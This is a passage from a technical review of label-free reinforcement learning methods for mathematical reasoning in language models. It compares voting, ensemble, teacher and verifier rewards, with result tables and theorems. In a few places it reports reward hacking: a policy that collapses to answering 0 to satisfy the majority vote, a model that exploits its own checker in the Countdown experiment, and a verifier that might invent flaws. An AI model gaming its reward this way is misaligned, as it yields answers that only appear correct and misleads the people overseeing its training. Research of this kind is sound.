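Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on six competition-style benchmarks. The strongest competing method was *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which takes votes from rephrased questions or from a slowly updated copy of the policy. The table gives average single-response accuracy and pass@8.

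| Training reward | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Self-judgement | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Frequency reward | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Intuitor | 33.7 | 48.3 |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Answer key | 38.9 | 55.5 |

RLER scored 2.2 points higher than the best earlier method and 1.4 points lower than training with the answer key. Its pass@8 was two points below the untrained model's, so it made the model more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve but left it unable to solve a few others. Pass@8 fell further with the other self-generated rewards.

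The rest of the table fits the theory less well. Self-judgement has a lower coupling than voting overall (though not necessarily on wrong rollouts), but it left the model far worse than before training. The frequency reward has lower noise than the vote in the group of sixteen, but it produced a much weaker model. The three measures describe what can go wrong with a reward, but none reliably predicts which reward will work best.

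Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also the model that improved under random rewards and had probably seen some of the older benchmarks. The arithmetic problems avoid that difficulty, and random rewards brought no improvement on them. On these problems, RLER with two policies raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 41.5% to 69.2%, while Intuitor raised it to 60.4% and training with the answer key raised it to 93.2%. RLER therefore achieved about half of the answer key's gain on arithmetic, compared with nine tenths on the competition benchmarks. The model's answers also lost more variety, with pass@16 falling from 89.2% to 72.2%.

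RLER also led the other label-free methods in other settings. Training Llama 3.1 8B with RLER on another mathematics collection raised its average from 13.5% to 16.2%, compared with 14.5% for Intuitor and 17.3% for training with the answer key. Its pass@8 also rose. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU multiple-choice test, RLER led Co-rewarding by only 0.3 points.

#### What each part contributes

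The selection rule should keep more rollouts when the pooled majority is right than when it is wrong, and it does, but the difference is small. It kept an average of 12.0 of the 16 rollouts when the majority was right and 11.3 when it was wrong. When the majority was wrong, 50.5% of the rewards left after selection were still wrong, down from 65.5% before selection.

Tan and colleagues write that the rule "aggressively filters" false positives. Wrong winners had 9.9 rollouts on average and correct winners had 12.1. If the rule kept nearly all the losing rollouts, as it does in the example, we estimate that it discarded about 47% of the wrong winners' rollouts, but also about 33% of the correct winners'.

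The ablation on the arithmetic problems, which used four policies, agrees that selection plays a small part.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One policy, majority vote | 57.4 |
| One policy, mixed reward | 63.2 |
| Four policies, pooled majority vote | 67.6 |
| Four policies, mixed reward | 69.6 |
| Four policies, mixed reward and selection (RLER) | 71.5 |

Pooling the votes accounts for 10 of the 14 points that RLER gained over a plain vote, and selection accounts for fewer than two. On the competition benchmarks, a single policy with the mixed reward scored 36.0%, three points above the majority vote, and the full method added only another 1.5 points. The ensemble's importance therefore appears to depend on the task, and part of its apparent benefit comes from the mixed reward, which also works with a single model.

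RLER is easier to set up than several of the single-model filters. When Tan and colleagues changed the two limits that rescale confidence, the average stayed between 36.9% and 37.5%, whereas small changes to the thresholds in SCRL or RESTRAIN could erase most of those methods' gains. RLER's accuracy also rose steadily as they added more unlabelled data.

The main drawback is memory use, which is about twice as high with two policies as with one, and about eight times as high with eight. The policies share a budget of sixteen rollouts, so the amount of sampling stays the same. Because the update uses only twelve of those rollouts, Tan and colleagues estimate that a training step with two policies takes 17% less computation than an ordinary one. With the same budget, four policies averaged 37.6% and eight averaged 37.2%, so there was little reason to use more than two.

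Two copies of one model can also learn only a limited amount from each other. At the start of training, the pooled vote was 0.5 points more accurate than the average policy's own vote. This advantage grew to 4.9 points, then shrank to 2.1 by the end. Both copies inherit the starting model's misconceptions, and splitting the training questions does not remove them.

### A second opinion from the same model

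Zhang and colleagues try to make the reward less dependent on the policy without training a second policy. To show the problem this dependence can cause, they give the example of a model trained on majority votes that works through a fraction problem correctly, finds that m = 109 and n = 33, and then gives m + n as 0. Majority voting rewards any answer that all the rollouts share, so a model can easily earn the reward by always answering 0.

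Co-rewarding-I gives the policy two versions of each question, the original and a paraphrase written by the larger model Qwen3-32B. The majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other. If the wording of one version leads the policy to a wrong answer, it may still answer the other correctly.

Co-rewarding-II takes the pseudo-label from a teacher, which is a copy of the policy that changes more slowly. The teacher writes its own eight rollouts for each question, and its majority answer decides the policy's rewards. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the policy's:

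teacher ← α × teacher + (1 − α) × policy

Zhang and colleagues raise α from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the policy at each step early on and 0.01% at each step late in training. The teacher is the reference model that GRPO already keeps in memory, so the method needs additional rollouts but no additional network. Co-rewarding-III combines both ideas by using the teacher's answers to one version of the question to label the other version.

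The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests after training on either MATH (7,500 problems) or DAPO-14k (about 14,000 problems).

| Model and training set | Majority vote | Co-rewarding-I | Co-rewarding-II | Co-rewarding-III | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 58.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 55.7 | 57.5 | 56.2 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 38.8 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 39.7 |
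| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | 57.9 | 57.4 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO-14k | 46.9 | 51.0 | 58.1 | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DAPO-14k | 35.0 | 36.1 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 40.7 |

On MATH, all three versions improved on the vote by up to three points. On DAPO-14k, the paraphrases helped much less than the teacher did, and training with Co-rewarding-I still collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that MATH questions are easier to rephrase in varied ways. A simpler weakness of paraphrasing is that a policy that answers 0 to everything gives matching answers however the question is worded. The slow teacher is less likely to reward those answers because it hasn't yet learned to give them.

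The teacher has to improve during training as well as change slowly. When Zhang and colleagues froze it, its pseudo-labels stayed about as accurate as at the start, and the average for Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-14k fell from 61.3% to 58.5%. But a teacher that follows the policy can also get worse when the policy does. This design protects best against sudden changes. It protects less well against mistakes that the model made confidently before training, because the teacher starts with the same mistakes.

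### Separately trained models as judges

Models from different developers are more likely to disagree about such mistakes. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, August 2026) pairs such models and bases each one's rewards entirely on the other's majority vote. Unlike RLER, which pools the votes, Co-RL does not let a policy help choose its own label.

Their theorem describes when this works. It simplifies a question to two possible answers, correct and wrong, and follows the probability p that a model gives the correct one. A model that learns from its own votes ends up always correct if p starts above one half, and always wrong if it starts below. When two models with probabilities p₁ and p₂ train each other at the same rate, both end up correct if

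p₁ + p₂ > 1

and both end up wrong if the sum is less than 1. A model that is right 90% of the time can thus rescue one that is right 20% of the time. Yang and colleagues emphasise this larger region in which both models succeed. The same condition has a cost, though. If the models start at 0.6 and 0.3, the better one would have reached the correct answer by itself, but training with its partner leads both to the wrong one. Pairing helps overall only if, on most questions, the model that is right is more confident than the other is wrong.

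Under Co-RL, the two policies from the divided group of sixteen would each learn from the other's vote. The second policy voted for B, the correct answer, so the first policy's only correct rollout would get an advantage of +2.65. The first policy voted for A, so the second policy's only A rollout would get +2.65 and its four correct rollouts would get a small penalty. The policies' starting probabilities of answering correctly, 1/8 and 4/8, add up to less than 1, so the theorem predicts that both would end up wrong. The theorem is too pessimistic when the wrong answers differ from one another, because a correct answer can then win with well under half of the votes.

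In the experiments, Qwen2.5-3B was trained with Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen2.5-7B with Llama 3.1 8B. One model in each pair was given rephrased questions. The table shows the average over seven tests of mathematics, programming and science.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | Best other label-free method | Co-RL | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 41.8 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
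| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL outscored every other label-free method by 0.8 to 2.0 points. It also outscored training on the answer key each time, even though its labels could not have been better. Training used only mathematics problems while the average includes other subjects, so training on the answer key may have transferred less well to those subjects. Gaps of half a point could also be chance.

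The case for pairing models from different families is that they disagreed more often. Before training, exactly one model of a mixed pair was right on 29% to 31% of problems, compared with 19% to 25% for two copies of the same model. By the end of training, the two votes agreed on 79.8% of problems for pairs from one family, 68.4% for mixed pairs, and 60.4% for mixed pairs with rephrased questions. Across twelve runs, lower agreement went with larger gains over TTRL (a correlation of 0.88). The partner need not be stronger. Qwen2.5-7B improved to 57.4% when it trained with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, but only to 55.8% when the smaller model acted as a one-way teacher. Developers must train and store two models, which doubles the computation and memory.

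#### Consensus among several models

A month earlier, Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had tried a panel of outside models that are not trained. Each member solves the question once, and their most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. Liu had the policy write eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K problems, kept up to two per problem that matched the label, and fine-tuned the policy on them. This is closer to the filtering in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* than to GRPO, since wrong solutions receive no penalty and the policy does not write new solutions during training. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

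| Policy | Source of the label | MATH500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Its own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Panel of other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Answer key | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Its own majority | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Panel of other models | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answer key | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

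For the small policy, the panel clearly did better than the policy's own majority vote on MATH500. For the larger policy, the panel did slightly worse than the majority vote on two of the three tests, although Liu writes that it matched or beat the majority vote on all three. Each figure comes from a single run. Using the answer key led to a smaller gain on GSM8K than using either label-free source, which suggests that results vary by several points between runs.

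Liu says the gap is narrower because a stronger policy's own votes are already reliable. That may be right, but the panel's strength could also explain it. The panel consisted of Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B, all larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and two of them specialise in mathematics. The small policy may have gained because better models labelled its data, whether or not their mistakes were independent of its own. The panel had no such advantage over the 7B policy's own votes.

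A comparison without training separates the two explanations better. Liu drew answers from four large models and compared repeated samples from one model with single samples from several, keeping average accuracy the same. On AIME 2024, mixing the models raised the accuracy of the vote by 12.5 to 16.7 points. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6, so the benefit of independence varied by test.

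#### Rewards for open-ended answers

Voting needs answers that a program can match, but scoring with another model can also help when there are no such answers. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) reward a response according to how probable its text is under a separate, frozen verifier model. The reward at each token is the log probability this verifier assigns to the token, and GRPO compares it with the rewards of the other responses at the same position.

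After training with a Gemma verifier, Qwen2.5-0.5B won 71.4% of comparisons against its untrained self, as judged by two other language models. When trained with a reward based on its own confidence, it won 58.0%. In a separate set of runs, the trained model won 63.0% with the starting model as verifier, 70.0% with the best verifier from another family, and 55.8% with a verifier that had random weights. Larger verifiers generally did better, so capability again accounts for some of the benefit. Gorbett and Shirazi tested only policies of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and they warn that longer training might teach a policy to copy the verifier's style, since the reward measures how unsurprising a response is, not whether it is true.

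### When models share the same mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, although all these methods assume that they don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong options, where two mistaken models would choose the same one a third of the time by chance. Actual agreement was substantially higher, and reached 97% for one pair of related Llama models. Models that shared a developer or an architecture agreed more. Agreement also rose with accuracy, so replacing a weak partner with a better one may make the partner's remaining mistakes more like the policy's.

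On a test of Colombian law, shared errors made voting less accurate than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

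Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, ask how much a more diverse pair of models helps. They consider two models that judge whether claims are true, and define false agreement as the chance that both accept a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

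Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces the share to 6.8%. A moderate improvement in accuracy can therefore help more than a moderate improvement in diversity.

Gorbett and colleagues found a pattern much like this example in 15 open models, whose judgements they read from the models' internal activity with simple classifiers called probes. With one kind of probe, choosing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the correlation fell. They also cite an estimate that a panel of nine leading models provides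 only about as much independent information as two votes.

This evidence comes from tasks that make shared errors likely. A true-or-false judgment has only one wrong answer, so two mistaken models always agree, and a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. A mathematics problem with a free numerical answer has many possible wrong answers, so two models that both fail will often give different ones. Liu's panel of four models was unanimously wrong on 0.4% of MATH500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Its unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH500, but only 70.2% on MMLU-Pro.

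Models can make the same mistake even in free-form answers. Liu examined the six GPQA questions on which the whole panel was marked wrong and found that two were grading errors. On one of the others, all four models followed the same textbook convention and gave the heat absorbed in forming a compound as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, when the expected answer was in kilojoules per gram. A policy trained on this panel's consensus would receive full reward for the same mistake, and the label would look safe by every measure of agreement.

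## The case that selection cannot fix a wrong majority

The chemistry mistake passed every test of agreement, and some researchers see this as a general limit of self-generated rewards. They argue that such rewards only sharpen the policy, making the answers it already prefers more probable, so no rule for choosing samples can correct a wrong preference. In their survey, Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that SCOPE and SCRL reduce the bias, but that the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers.

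He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, turn this argument into a theorem about the majority vote. Zuo had earlier led the work on TTRL, the method they criticize.

### How voting sharpens the policy

The theorem describes an idealised version of training. At each step, the new policy π maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_k)

where π_k is the policy at the start of the step and β sets the cost of moving away from it. The solution multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. With majority-vote rewards of 1 and 0, a winning answer that had a total probability of p before the update has a probability at the optimum of

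p* = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Suppose that the vote shares in the group of sixteen are the policy's true probabilities, that β = 1, and that each update reaches its optimum.

| Updates | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C, D and E together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
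| 3 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If A were correct, its probability would rise in exactly the same way.

He and colleagues prove that the winning answer's probability converges to 1 if these updates continue. Once it is close to 1, each step multiplies the remaining gap by about e^(−1/β), or 0.37 when β = 1. The final policy gives only the answer that won the first vote. It can still reach that answer through different lines of reasoning, in the same proportions as the original model did.

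The full proof assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum. In place of the second assumption, the theorem as stated requires only that the winner's probability rise at every step. That is not enough, because the probability could rise forever from 0.375 without passing 0.5. Real updates cover only part of the distance to their optimum, so convergence is slower than in the table.

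He and colleagues tested the theorem by training on four MATH500 problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The winning answers' share of the votes rose from between 7% and 15% to about 99% after 50 steps, and the winner never changed. This test favours the theorem, since a vote over so many rollouts almost always picks the policy's most probable answer. They used only eight rollouts in most of their experiments. If we draw eight from a policy with the probabilities in the table's first row, B gets more votes than A about a third of the time, so the winner could easily change early in training.

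In this idealised training, the KL penalty measures distance from the latest policy, which also moves, so it doesn't stop the drift. A penalty tied to the original model would stop A's probability at 0.62 when β = 1. But penalties in practice are much weaker, and with β = 0.005, which He and colleagues tried, the same formula puts A's probability at practically 1.

### What this means for selection rules

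The same solution also tells us how any rule that changes the rewards affects two competing answers. If A earns r_A and B earns r_B, the ratio of their probabilities after the update is

new ratio of A to B = old ratio × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Reducing A's reward slows the rise in A's probability but doesn't change its final value. If A earns 0.375 instead of 1, its probability goes from 0.38 to 0.47, 0.56 and 0.65 over three updates, and still converges to 1. Abstaining leaves the ratio of A's probability to B's unchanged, and so does SCRL when its negative labels push A and B up equally. TTRL-Guard's minority reward narrows the gap between A's reward and B's, but A still earns more.

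B can overtake A only if the rule rewards B more, and vote counts alone provide no basis for doing so. A rule that uses other information, such as SCOPE's weighting of votes by confidence, might reward B more. The theorem therefore rules out correcting a wrong majority by counting votes, but not by using some other signal inside the model.

He and colleagues also sketch an extension of their argument to confidence rewards. The sketch relies on the claim that a more probable response always earns a higher reward. That is true of RLSC, which rewards a response with its own probability, but not of rewards that average over tokens. For example, a two-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a probability of 0.25. It is less probable than a one-token response with a probability of 0.4, but its average over tokens is higher. The sketch leaves out self-certainty, the reward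 in Intuitor, which they argue separately also favours concentrated distributions. They claim that all self-generated rewards sharpen the policy, but they prove this only for the majority vote and give plausible arguments for the others.

### Training on one problem at a time

To test whether training corrects a model's mistakes or only reinforces its existing preferences, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH500 problems. Each run made 100 passes over its problem, with eight rollouts sampled per pass. The reward was the average log-probability of a rollout's tokens, so it favoured confident responses rather than popular answers. They tracked the model's greedy answer, which it gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

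The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, its correctness stayed the same and the model became more confident in it. The experiment used only one model and one reward, and with so few problems, the true rate of change could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

The two corrected problems complicate the critics' case. On both, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct, and training moved the model towards that rollout. A signal from inside the model can therefore correct the model's preferred answer if it gives a higher reward to a correct one. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong.

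### Where training does more than sharpen

If the theorem described the whole of training, a model could never beat its original majority vote. Yet under TTRL some models did, and the gap remains even when the original vote is very large. He and colleagues report that a vote over 1,024 rollouts scored 50.8% with the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 68.1% for single responses after training. (They give the test as AIME 2024, but 68.1% is TTRL's published score on AMC.)

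This is probably because the theorem treats each question in isolation, whereas every update changes parameters that the model uses for all questions. He and colleagues demonstrated this with six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong. Training on any one of them still turned the greedy answers to two other problems from wrong to right. However, these two were favourable test problems because they were the same two that the model had corrected when it trained on them directly, so its confidence already favoured the right answers.

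A broader test used 32 problems on which the untrained model's most frequent answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC rose slightly during training, but on the 32 problems the majority answer was never right after the first 100 steps. Training on a wrong majority can improve a model's accuracy on other problems, as with the deliberately wrong labels in *Spurious Rewards*, but here it did not correct the majority. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) takes a more favourable view of voting and tries to explain when it can replace verification.

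Shared parameters can also do harm that the theorem does not predict. Lin and colleagues found problems on which the correct answer usually won the vote early in training but almost never did later. The theorem explains why a wrong winner persists, but it cannot explain these reversals because it assumes that the winner stays the same.

He and colleagues found a similar result in one of their tests. They labeled each of 1,024 questions once by majority vote, then made 1,024 training updates with those labels fixed. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on three mathematics competitions fell to zero. Sharpening alone would not reduce accuracy to zero, because the model's most likely answer before this training was correct for some of the competition problems.

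### Two kinds of voting error

Haoyu Wang and colleagues work out, in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, which voting errors more sampling can remove. They simplify each question to two possible answers, one correct and one wrong, and write the chance that a vote is wrong as

error = bias + (1 − 2 × bias) × variation

The population-majority bias is 0 if the policy's more probable answer is correct and 1 if it is wrong. It is the error that would remain in a vote over unlimited rollouts. The finite-rollout variation is the chance that a vote over a limited sample picks the less probable answer. The error of the limited vote equals the variation when the bias is 0, and 1 minus the variation when the bias is 1. In the second case, the vote is right only if it picks the policy's less probable answer.

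If a fraction ρ of the policy's rollouts are correct and m of them vote, then

variation ≤ e^(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²)

This limit shrinks exponentially as m grows. The table compares a question the policy gets right 60% of the time with one it gets right 40% of the time. We calculated the actual errors from the binomial distribution.

| Rollouts | Error at 60% correct, limit | Error at 60% correct, actual | Error at 40% correct, limit | Error at 40% correct, actual |
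|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | at most 0.52 | 0.12 | at least 0.48 | 0.88 |
| 65 | at most 0.27 | 0.05 | at least 0.73 | 0.95 |

Doubling the number of rollouts more than halves the chance of a wrong label on the easier question but raises it on the harder one.

In general, we cannot tell from the votes which kind of question the model is answering. In the group of sixteen, A leads B by six votes to five. A policy that preferred B six to five would produce this split five sixths as often as one that preferred A six to five, so the sample is weak evidence of which answer the policy prefers. A thousand more rollouts would settle that, but we still would not know which answer is correct.

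Wang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the trained model's error. One term in the bound shrinks with more questions and another shrinks with more rollouts. A third term, the fraction of questions on which the policy prefers the wrong answer, shrinks with neither. The bound assumes a fixed policy, so it does not prove that the bias must survive training. If an update on one question changes the model's preference on another, the fraction changes too.

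The 40% case, like Co-RL's theorem, allows only two answers, which makes it look worse than it is when wrong answers are spread across many values. Even so, wrong majorities are common on hard tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards in reinforcement learning, cites a study in which the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty.

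### Repairing only the sampling error

Wang and colleagues accept that they cannot remove the bias without outside information, and they built a selection method aimed only at the variation. They call it prompt-conditional distributionally robust DPO (PC-Dr.DPO), and it is a variant of direct preference optimisation. It samples 32 rollouts per question, chooses one answer as the pseudo-label, and forms eight pairs, each with one rollout that gives the chosen answer and one that does not. Within each question, pair i gets a weight proportional to

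ν_i^(1/T), with T = 2 × vote share

where ν_i is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the current update moves the policy towards the preferred rollout in the pair. When the vote is weak, T is small and most of the weight goes to pairs with a high ν. Those pairs need little further change, so the question has less influence on the model.

Suppose a question has two pairs, with ν at 0.8 and 0.4. The first pair gets 60% of the weight if the vote share is 0.875 and 72% if it is 0.375. At the lower share, Wang and colleagues' limit on the size of the update is also about 13% lower, so the correction is mild. The formula also implies that the weighting has no effect at the start of each training step, when the policy is identical to the one that wrote the rollouts, so every ν is 0.5 and all pairs count equally. The vote share matters only after updates within the same step have moved the policy.

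From the second step onwards, the method also changes how it picks the pseudo-label. For each answer, it adds up how much the last update raised the log-probability of the rollouts that reached it, then chooses the answer with the highest total. This probably stops the label from changing with every sample, but it may also preserve a wrong label that the last update favoured.

A cache has a similar effect. The first time all the rollouts for a question agree, the method stores them. If it later chooses a different answer, it discards the new pairs and trains on the stored rollouts. This enforces the stable winner that He and colleagues assume. Removing the cache lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on MATH500 from 58.4% to 56.3%.

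Wang and colleagues tested the other two parts by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without each in turn. Holding T constant lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH500. Choosing the label by an ordinary vote lowered it to 44.6% and 71.4%, respectively. The weighting therefore mattered more on AMC, and the choice of label mattered more on MATH500. The 3.8-point drop on AMC is surprisingly large for such a mild correction.

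Across six benchmarks and five models, PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest of three other label-free methods in 24 of 30 settings. The other methods were TTRL, Co-rewarding with paraphrased questions, and RENT, which rewards low entropy. Every method collapsed in two of those 24 settings.

| Benchmark | Better | Equal | Worse | All methods collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
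| AIME 2025 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| AMC | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| MATH500 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPQA | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MMLU-Pro (mathematics) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues report each run's final checkpoint instead of its best, which makes the comparison fair in one important way. But five of the 18 wins are by less than a point. The largest gains came on MMLU-Pro, where TTRL had made some of the models worse. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 39.5%, fell to 10.9% with TTRL, but rose to 45.3% with PC-Dr.DPO.

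The results on AIME 2025 fit the theory well. The untrained models answered between 0.3% and 8.0% of those problems correctly, so most of the voting errors were probably due to bias. PC-Dr.DPO never beat the best competitor on this benchmark. In one of the collapsed runs, the average vote share approached 100% while almost none of the pseudo-labels were correct.

### Rewards from outside the policy

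If correcting the bias requires outside information, the obvious remedy is to base the reward on a source other than the policy. Votes from other models are only a partial remedy, because those models may make the same mistake. He et al. favour two other sources. One is existing text, where the model is rewarded for correctly predicting a document's next words.

The other source is tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. Finding an integral can be difficult, for example, but a program can test a proposed one by calculating its value at several points. A computer can also run code against tests or check a formal proof line by line. Unlike a vote, these checks stay equally reliable as the policy changes.

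The sampled responses often include a correct answer that a check could find. *TRUER* compares how often a set of 32 responses contains a correct answer with how often the majority vote selects it. A gap remained even after TTRL training, and it was especially large for a small Qwen3 model on AMC.

#### The Countdown experiment

He and colleagues tested this idea on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For the numbers 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, one solution is 2 × 3 + 7. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote an expression and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether the expression used each number once and reached the target, and this judgment was the reward.

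Both models became much more accurate with this reward than with one based on their average log-probability. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the policy began to exploit its own checker. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of truly correct expressions kept rising.

The experiment favors self-verification over confidence, but it is weak evidence that self-verification avoids the limits of self-generated rewards. He et al. say only that the recovered reward accuracy was above 0.5, which is not high for a yes-or-no verdict. They did not compare self-verification with a majority vote. The runs lasted about 600 steps, while their most stable majority-vote run took about 1,000 steps to collapse.

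The result also depended on how well the model followed instructions, a weakness that checking with a compiler would not have. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two checking prompts, which told it to reject invalid expressions and not to look for its own solution. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

He and colleagues define an external reward as one that comes from a mechanism independent of the model's internal state. Self-verification does not meet that definition, because the policy checks its own answers. Only the puzzle's rule comes from outside, and the model can apply it with simple arithmetic. This may explain why self-judgement worked here but left Tan and colleagues' model less accurate than before training, since judging a solution to a competition problem can be as hard as solving it.

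#### Automatic labels for proofs

Mathematical proofs are a harder test, because no short calculation shows whether a proof written in ordinary language is valid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that lists the flaws in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. They then used these scores as rewards for a model that writes proofs.

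A verifier could learn to give the right score while inventing flaws to justify it. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. When they added its feedback to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 by the meta-verifier's own rating, and the scores were as accurate as before.

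As the proofs improved, labelling them by hand became slower, so Shao and colleagues automated it. For each new proof:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a flaw several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof gets 1. Otherwise, they discard it or send it to an expert.

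This rule can overrule the majority. Suppose that five of eight analyses approve a proof, one gives it 0.5 and two give it 0, and that two valid analyses are enough to set the score. If the meta-verifier confirms both of the lowest scores, the proof gets 0. The method relies on a flaw being easier to confirm than to find.

The automatic rule can succeed where a majority vote would fail, because it gives a proof full marks only if no analysis finds a genuine flaw. If the verifier detects a particular flaw only one time in ten, a majority of its analyses will almost always approve the proof. But the chance that every analysis misses the flaw is 43% with eight analyses and about 0.1% with 64. More analyses cannot help if the verifier never detects the flaw or the meta-verifier usually rejects the objection, and the proof is then wrongly rewarded.

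Automatic labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. Experts also graded the final model's best proofs for several competitions. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These grades are much stronger evidence than agreement between the model and its own verifier would be.

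But human experts scored both the first proofs and the analyses that trained the meta-verifier. The proof writer and the verifier are also not independent, because the writer started each round as a copy of the verifier, and from the second round the verifier started from a model that combined both skills. When Shao and colleagues had a proof writer grade its own work without training in self-assessment, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Their results show that a model can extend human standards to new proofs, but they don't show that it can do without those standards.

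#### Combining outside checks with selection

A formal proof checker is more clearly external. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Checking the Checkers* cites a method that uses a Lean proof to decide whether to reward the majority answer. In one example, the model trained this way averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% for one trained with the true answers. This result is close to what Tan and colleagues found when they used the answer key to remove every false positive. Abstaining works well when outside information identifies the wrong majorities. Lean can provide that information only if the formal statement means the same as the original question, which is hard to ensure outside mathematics.

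Even an unreliable outside check can help if the selection rule does not rely on it too heavily. *Checking the Checkers* describes a verifier that used software tools and had a precision of only 25% to 39%, so most of the answers it approved were wrong. Weighting the votes by its verdicts still beat a plain majority vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the same verdicts to discard answers made the results worse.

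## How well agreement and confidence identify correct answers

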